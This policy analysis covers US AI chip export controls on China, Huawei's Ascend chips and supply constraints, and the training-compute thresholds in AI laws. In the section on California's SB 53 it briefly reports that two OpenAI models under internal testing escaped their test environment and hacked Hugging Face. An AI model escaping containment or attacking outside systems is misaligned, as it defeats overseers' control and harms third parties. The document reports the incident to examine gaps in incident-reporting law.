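The limits described so far apply to chips physically shipped to China. A Chinese company that couldn't import a B200 could still rent thousands of them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its model over the internet. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, says the rule should prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

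The new control depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered rather than where the chips are located. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million.

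The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 85 Rubin GPUs, so one Rubin rack with 72 GPUs stays below it and two exceed it. This is very strict for training large models, because 758 H100s running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The rule is less strict about running AI models than about training them. The 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to several that an operator has linked into one system. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. Ten separate clusters are nearly useless for one large training run but work well for serving customers. The rule also relies on data-centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a shell company could hide that.

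The rule also covers chips already abroad that switch to a prohibited use, so operators can't avoid it by changing customers later. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of these older arrangements contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

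The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also formally removes most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration had never enforced.

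### Should China get last generation's chips?

When Commerce opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, the chip was one generation behind the best US hardware, and it has been two behind since Rubin began shipping. Supporters of such sales, above all Sacks, argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips. They say a total ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and Cambricon, fund their next designs and give up American influence. They also argue that selling an older generation earns money for US companies and the Treasury while the best chips stay with American developers.

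In the short run, Chinese developers would mostly buy American chips as well as Chinese ones, not instead of them as this argument assumes. China's factories can't meet demand, so Chinese chipmakers can probably sell everything they produce whether or not Nvidia is in the market. China's government has also shown that it will limit imports to protect them. Khawam reports that Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". The argument is stronger over five or ten years, when lost sales could slow investment in Chinese chip design. The June text would require Commerce to assess whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it had access to American chips, which would have been useful to know before choosing either policy.

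Opponents say that an older chip is not much of a handicap. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a developer limited to Hopper chips pays about 1.8 times as much for the same arithmetic as one with B200s and needs about 1.6 times as much electricity. The electricity gap is larger against Rubin, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. These are real costs, but a well-funded company can pay them and buy more chips to make up for the slower speed. A limit on speed without a strict limit on quantity therefore mainly raises the cost of Chinese AI development rather than preventing it.

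They also doubt that anyone could enforce the conditions. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who found that Commerce would find it very hard to verify what happens to chips in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that no policy on chip exports to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". He would ban all AI chip sales to China.

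Scarcity is another reason to refuse to sell H200s to China. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the AI OVERWATCH Act, argues that US firms shouldn't have to wait in line behind Chinese customers. The H200 doesn't compete with Rubin for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, but it does need high-bandwidth memory. The memory in 900,000 H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, would be enough for about 470,000 B300s, which together have more computing power. As long as memory is short, selling the older chip to China could deprive other buyers of at least as much computing power as China gains.

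The evidence so far favors not selling H200-class chips to China in large numbers, mainly because Chinese developers are short of chips and the promised dependence on American hardware has not appeared. The case against selling chips like the L2 is weaker because they add little to China's computing power. Either conclusion could change if Chinese factories start to meet domestic demand, because a ban would then reduce American companies' sales without leaving Chinese developers short of chips.

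## Huawei's Ascend roadmap under export controls

US export controls bar Huawei from having TSMC make its chips and from buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei still designs China's leading AI accelerators, the Ascend line, but it depends more each year on Chinese suppliers to make them, so its progress is the best evidence of what the controls achieve.

### The roadmap and what had shipped by late 2026

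Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the roadmap in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (September 2025). Huawei planned a new generation every year, each with twice the computing speed of the last. The first, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The 950DT has faster memory and is for training and generating text. Some of the memory figures in the table come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

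| | 950PR | 950DT | 960 | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced in 2025 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 8-bit PFLOP/s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4-bit PFLOP/s | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s |
| Interconnect, both directions | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Status in early December 2026 | On sale in small numbers | First cluster running | Moved up to 2027's first and third quarters | Still planned for 2028 |

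Huawei has kept to these dates so far, but with few chips. In September 2026 Xu told journalists that 950PR supply was "not very big" and that 950DT systems were still in testing. He expected large-scale supply around the end of the year, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). The first 950DT cluster began operating in mid-November and serves foreign customers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at about $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, a price Epoch AI considers a reasonable assumption, the whole budget would buy 7,500 chips, with the computing power of about 3,800 H100s. Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*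 (2026).

Huawei has also split the 960 into two versions and moved the launch of the training version, the 960DT, up by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) puts the 960DT's launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR's in the third. The 960DT keeps the originally planned memory size and bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

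### Ascend and Nvidia, chip by chip

The next table compares each Ascend chip with Nvidia's best chip of the same year. Rubin has 4.8 times the memory bandwidth of its Ascend counterpart if its bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second, as listed on Nvidia's product page, and 5.5 times if it is 22, the figure Epoch AI uses. The range for Rubin Ultra is wide because Nvidia may have halved the design.

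| Year | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 910C | B300 | 2.8 times (16-bit) | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 950DT | Rubin | 17.5 times (8-bit and 4-bit) | 4.8 to 5.5 times |
| 2027 | 960DT | Rubin Ultra | 9 to 18 times (4-bit) | About 3 times |
| 2028 | 970 | Feynman | Not published | Not published |

The jump in 2026 is partly because Rubin gains much more from short number formats than earlier chips did. But the 950 is also smaller than the 910C, with two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of about 665. Epoch AI counts a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5, so Huawei's newest chip does less arithmetic than the one before it unless developers can use 4-bit numbers.

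Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 came out. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is smaller per dollar than per chip. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, then per dollar the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth. At those prices, the 950DT might be decent value for generating text if Huawei's software uses the chip's capacity as fully as Nvidia's does.

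### CloudMatrix and the cost of joining weak chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all 384 are sending at once. A chip in Nvidia's Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71 chips in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes per second to chips outside it.

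The power figures in the next table are estimates that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 (B200) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 13 TB | 3.8 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 560 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's rack in 16-bit arithmetic and holds much larger models, but it uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. Nvidia's rack is much faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't support. Huawei's system also needs nearly 7,000 optical modules, about 18 per chip, while Nvidia's rack uses copper for its internal connections. Each optical module adds cost, draws power and can fail.

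Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei has spread its systems among more than 370 customers, but one developer with 1,000 full systems running at 30% utilisation could complete the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples in about 13 days. The run would need 560 megawatts and use around $14 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is a modest part of the cost, and finding a site with that much power is the harder problem. Such a site would also be easier for outsiders to spot than an Nvidia cluster of the same speed.

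The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only networking equipment. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's Rubin rack and 6.7 times the computing power. He counted each Nvidia die as a chip. If each package counts as one chip, Huawei's system has 114 times as many. He was also comparing a system that fills a hall of 1,000 square metres with a single rack, and Nvidia's system is about 25 times as fast per cabinet.

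At this size, Huawei can no longer connect every chip to every other at full speed. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the SuperPoD, so data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can get congested. The advertised 2 terabytes per second (1 in each direction) is the speed of each chip's own connection to the network, and the rate between two distant chips may be much lower. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge this. Mixture-of-experts models may suit the system fairly well, because running them involves sending many small messages between chips and they benefit from the large memory.

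For the Ascend 960, Huawei first planned a system of 15,488 chips but in September 2026 presented one with 4,096. The smaller system has half as many chips as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD but about the same 8-bit speed. Huawei's new optical units replace 40,000 ordinary modules in this system and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei didn't explain why it reduced the size. It may have been short of chips and memory, or few customers may have wanted the larger version.

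### Training large models on Ascend

Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. In 2025 its researchers, who know the chips best, reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That takes about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the example run. They also reported 30% utilisation for a later mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, trained on about 6,000 chips.

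Outside developers have had more trouble. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, which it considers years behind. Huawei has since opened up much of CANN and changed the 950's design so that programmers can write code for it in a style closer to CUDA. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026, still a small community.

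Xu called the results of training on the 950DT "pretty good" and expects many developers to use it from 2027. DeepSeek plans to pretrain its V5 model on Ascend, according to broker research cited in 中财网's *昇腾960超节点提前量产 芯模协同加速国产AI算力突围* (2026). A finished V5 trained on Ascend would be much better evidence that the chips work for training than either statement, because DeepSeek has already failed once to train a model on Ascend and could compare the chips with Nvidia's.

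### SMIC's process and yield

Chip factories print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. TSMC has machines that use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. Export controls prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from getting those machines, so it has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. SMIC can still print fine patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, a method called multipatterning, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

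SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to increase this density by only 20%. The Ascend 970 should be four times as fast as the 950, so if speed grows in proportion to the number of transistors, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much silicon per chip, or roughly 2,700 square millimetres. That is more than three dies of the largest printable size. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds could reduce this, but most of the improvement has to come from larger packages, which are harder to make without faults.

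The share of working dies, or yield, falls steeply with size. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Epoch AI illustrates how die size affects them by assuming that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's. Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer would then yield about 9 chips like the 910C or 31 like the 950. Although each 950 is slower, a wafer of them would provide about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. This probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

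Huawei's long-term response to export controls is LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits. Huawei is using it first in small phone chips and plans to bring it to Ascend in 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies because they are more likely to contain defects, and every layer has to work. At the assumed defect rate, only about 1% of two-layer stacks with 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Nvidia's Feynman, due two years earlier, will also use stacked dies, which should be much denser than Huawei's.

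### The supply of high-bandwidth memory

Memory limits Huawei's output even more than SMIC does, according to Epoch AI. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, it will depend on Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

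The main Chinese supplier of HBM is CXMT, whose product is about two generations behind the best. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM wafer starts will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A second Chinese supplier, XMC, is much smaller. Huawei has to share CXMT's output with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers.

Huawei says the 950 uses two kinds of HBM of its own, HiBL in the 950PR and HiZQ in the 950DT, though someone else still has to manufacture them. HiBL may not be HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI points to its low bandwidth, half that of the 910C's memory, and to a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch thinks HiBL resembles LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. If so, Huawei used cheaper memory in the 950PR to save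 scarce HBM for the 950DT.

### How many Ascends in 2026?

Estimates of the number of Ascend chips already differ by a factor of four for 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000 and the research firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output, which would mean about 600,000 of that chip, based on Bloomberg's 2025 figure. Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 million chips, based on how many each source of memory can support. The last column of the table applies Epoch AI's conversion rates to each row.

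| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese LPDDR-like memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The smuggling figures are the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls them highly speculative. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would produce about 500,000 H100-equivalents, close to the roughly 450,000 implied by Khawam's comparison between the H200 cap and the output of Chinese factories.

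Huawei said in September that it was deploying and testing a training cluster of 256,000 cards, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. If all the cards are 950DTs, the cluster needs 80% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for the whole year. Either Huawei was still far from finishing the cluster, or it is making more chips than outsiders think.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents using only Chinese HBM, around 1% of Nvidia's output. This excludes chips with cheaper memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. If Huawei also sold 750,000 of those chips a year, each as fast as the Ascend 960, its share would rise to nearly 2%. Even smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers would raise its share to only about 11%, and the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion.

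Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei but growing quickly. It sold about 110,000 of its main chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, up from 25,000 the year before. Each is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so the 2025 total equals fewer than 30,000 H100s. Bloomberg reports a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. SMIC makes chips for both Cambricon and Huawei, so the two compete for wafers as well as memory.

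### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small share of computing power production. Its output is limited because SMIC lacks the newest lithography machines and because foreign suppliers aren't allowed to sell it the memory it needs. Xu himself says that Huawei can't make enough to meet demand in China. Huawei's output in H100-equivalents grew by about two thirds from 2025 to 2026 on Epoch AI's figures, but worldwide sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei is falling further behind.

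Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers, and their best example is Cambricon. After the United States restricted the H20 in 2025, Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold, its average price rose by 26% in yuan, and four new companies joined its five largest customers. Huawei believes it now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. Xu says China "will not accept a future in which others decide" what it can buy. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips also have a strong reason to fix the problems in Huawei's software, and each model they train on Ascend makes the next one easier to train.

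The resulting supply chain would be largely beyond American control. Washington can't require location checks in Ascend chips or make SMIC report how many dies it produces. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. That warning may deter companies that do business in the United States, but it is unlikely to deter Chinese AI developers.

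Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different controls. Bans on selling chips to China increase demand for Ascend, while restrictions on equipment and memory limit how many Huawei can make. Huawei already sells all it can produce, so extra demand raises its prices and improves its software but adds few chips in the short run. China was already building its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, and Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019. The controls have probably sped up that effort, but it started from such a low base that they still reduce China's computing power for the rest of this decade. The critics' case would be much stronger if CXMT met its HBM targets early and a leading Chinese developer trained its best model on Ascend.

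### The MATCH Act

If equipment is what limits Huawei, gaps between countries' equipment controls matter a great deal. To connect the layers in HBM and stacked processors, manufacturers etch deep holes in the silicon and fill them with copper. US rules restrict the etching machines that America's Lam Research sells for this, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell comparable ones. Most machines for bonding the layers are also unrestricted. Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

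The MATCH Act would force allies to tighten their own controls on China, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). The most important machines it could affect are ASML's DUV systems. SMIC needs more of them than TSMC would for the same output, because multipatterning sends each wafer through the machine more often. A ban on new sales would slow SMIC's expansion but leave its existing machines running. Those machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on parts and repairs would hurt SMIC sooner.

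The Dutch government says the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry. Losing foreign suppliers would also give Chinese factories more reason to buy from domestic toolmakers such as Naura, which introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. But Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so the bill's lithography restrictions could limit Chinese output for several years.

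The negotiated defence bill includes the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for final votes. Members of both parties support the new export controls, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

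## Legal thresholds for training compute as chips improve

Export rules classify chips by speed, while laws on AI developers mostly classify models by the number of operations used to train them. These training-compute thresholds don't refer to chips, but they still become outdated as chips improve. As operations get cheaper, more developers can afford to train models that exceed a fixed threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

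### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
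| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |

In the EU, a model above the training-compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still lists the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

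California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the largest developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state doesn't prescribe a standard for managing them.

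New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, compute costs above $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

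Two earlier American measures used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The 2023 executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that exceeded it and cost more than $100 million to train.

California may soon expand its AI safety law, SB 53. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state found that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower FLOP threshold wouldn't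 have helped, because the gap was in which incidents developers have to report.

In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards, and state legislators introduced several AI bills in December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it in Congress.

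### What it costs to cross a line

The next table shows how long 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation take to reach each threshold and what the run costs. For owned chips, it assumes a price of $26,000 for an H100, $37,000 for a B200 and $80,000 for a Rubin, the middle of the earlier guesses. It also assumes that each chip needs $12,000 of servers and networks and runs for four years without idle time. The chips use 1.3, 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatts each, and electricity and the building together cost $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The rental prices are from late November 2026, at $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200.

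| Chip and number format | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 | Cost of 10^25, owned | Cost of 10^26, owned | Cost of 10^26, rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29 | 289 | $9.3 million | $93 million | $205 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 14 | 145 | $4.7 million | $47 million | $102 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 13 | 129 | $5.2 million | $52 million | $294 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 6 | 64 | $2.6 million | $26 million | $147 million |
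| Rubin, 16-bit | 7 | 72 | $5.4 million | $54 million | No public price |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.7 | 17 | $1.2 million | $12 million | No public price |

For a chip owner, the cost of 10^26 FLOP falls from $93 million on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic to about $12 million on Rubins in 8-bit arithmetic, or $10 to $15 million across the range of guessed prices. Most of the drop comes from switching to 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin run costs about as much as a B200 run.

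The laws count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. US export rules avoid this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. If the laws did the same, a training run of 10^26 operations in 8 bits would count half as much as the same number in 16 bits, and the thresholds would become outdated more slowly.

Companies that rent chips haven't gained from newer ones yet, because B200s still cost more per operation to rent than H100s. If rental prices fall back towards what owners pay, it will suddenly become much cheaper for these companies to train models above the legal compute threshold.

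### How many more developers could cross

Developers rarely want a single training run to last much longer than 100 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,650 Rubins using 8-bit arithmetic. The Rubins would fill 23 racks. Including servers and networks, the H100s cost $1.1 billion and the Rubins around $150 million. For 10^25 FLOP, the H100 hardware costs $110 million and the Rubin hardware, which fits in three racks, costs $15 million.

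The number of newcomers can only be guessed roughly, because nobody publishes a list of how much every possible developer could spend. Among companies generally, halving a size limit roughly doubles the number of companies above it. If AI budgets follow the same pattern, a sevenfold fall in hardware cost would let about seven times as many developers afford to reach each threshold. Five that could afford 10^26 on H100s would become about 35, and 20 that could afford 10^25 would become about 140. The real numbers would probably be lower, because most companies with the money have no reason to train a large general-purpose model when they can pay to use someone else's.

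Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection reflects growth in spending as well as better chips. The leading developers have had enough computing power to cross this threshold for some time. Among the five developers whose chip holdings Epoch AI estimated with a published range, xAI had the fewest chips, and it could have finished a 10^26 FLOP run in about five days using all of them.

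### Algorithmic progress and who benefits

Hardware is only one reason that training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the path from money to performance into two steps:

operations = hardware price-performance applied to the money invested

model performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to those operations

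Both steps improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year. Both come from the same improvements, so the developers who spend the most move ahead while others reach the level those developers had earlier.

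Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times in four years, so a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need about 1.6 × 10^24 at the end, well below every threshold in the table of laws. Its training cost would fall from $93 million on H100s to roughly $200,000 on Rubins (the access effect). A developer who still spent $93 million would get 7.5 times as many operations, each 64 times as effective (the performance effect).

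Small developers will probably gain less than this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help little or even do harm in small training runs, but help much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. Leading companies also publish fewer of their methods than they used to.

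The largest developers have also increased their spending, which widens their lead. Their lead shrinks when better performance stops being useful, as happened long ago with software that reads handwritten digits. It can also disappear suddenly if a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them.

If Pilz and colleagues are right, a threshold set near the largest runs covers new dangerous capabilities when they first appear, but not when smaller developers reproduce them a few years later. They conclude that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare defences. They also mention that some biological models could be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar models could be dangerous without coming near any of these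 thresholds.

### Frontier models below 10^26

This argument assumes that the most capable models need the largest training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that they don't always need runs above the American threshold. The company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the article as saying that many used "considerably less", and cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as clarifying that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

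SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model trained with, say, 8 × 10^25 FLOP without having to publish one. The company is still subject to the law if it has trained any model above the threshold. The word "most" suggests that it has, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that its Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so it probably still covers all of the leading Claude models, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth of 10^26.

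backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to attract attention might soon be enough. On the table's assumptions, 10,000 Rubins could do 8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 13 days. But Anthropic's models also depend on unpublished algorithms and on a great many smaller experiments, which don't count towards the final run's total. A group with the same number of chips but without that knowledge would build a worse model. The danger is greater if the algorithms leak, and a limit on compute can't prevent that.

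### What counts as training

The EU's guidelines let a developer calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak FLOP/s and their utilisation.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models, applies this formula stage by stage. In one small trial, eight B200s ran for 900 seconds at 30% utilisation, which comes to 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP. The total for the largest model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using the utilisation measured at each stage of training a smaller model. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half that total. The choice of utilisation figure could determine whether the EU's duties apply to a developer near the 10^25 line, but it didn't matter for this model, because even 100% utilisation would give only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

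Thomson's developers continued training existing models, and their total leaves out the original training. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. California's count includes the original run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Read literally, this rule could make a small company a "frontier developer" for fine-tuning a freely available model that someone else had trained with 10^26 FLOP, which legislators probably didn't intend.

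**Reinforcement learning** makes total training compute harder to define. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, and training on it takes about six. If a model writes ten answers and the developer trains on only the best one, generation takes about 20 operations per weight for each token used in training. A count that left out generation would include less than a quarter of the work. Developers can also continue reinforcement learning after releasing a model. A model released at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could cross California's threshold months later if its developer added another 3 × 10^25.

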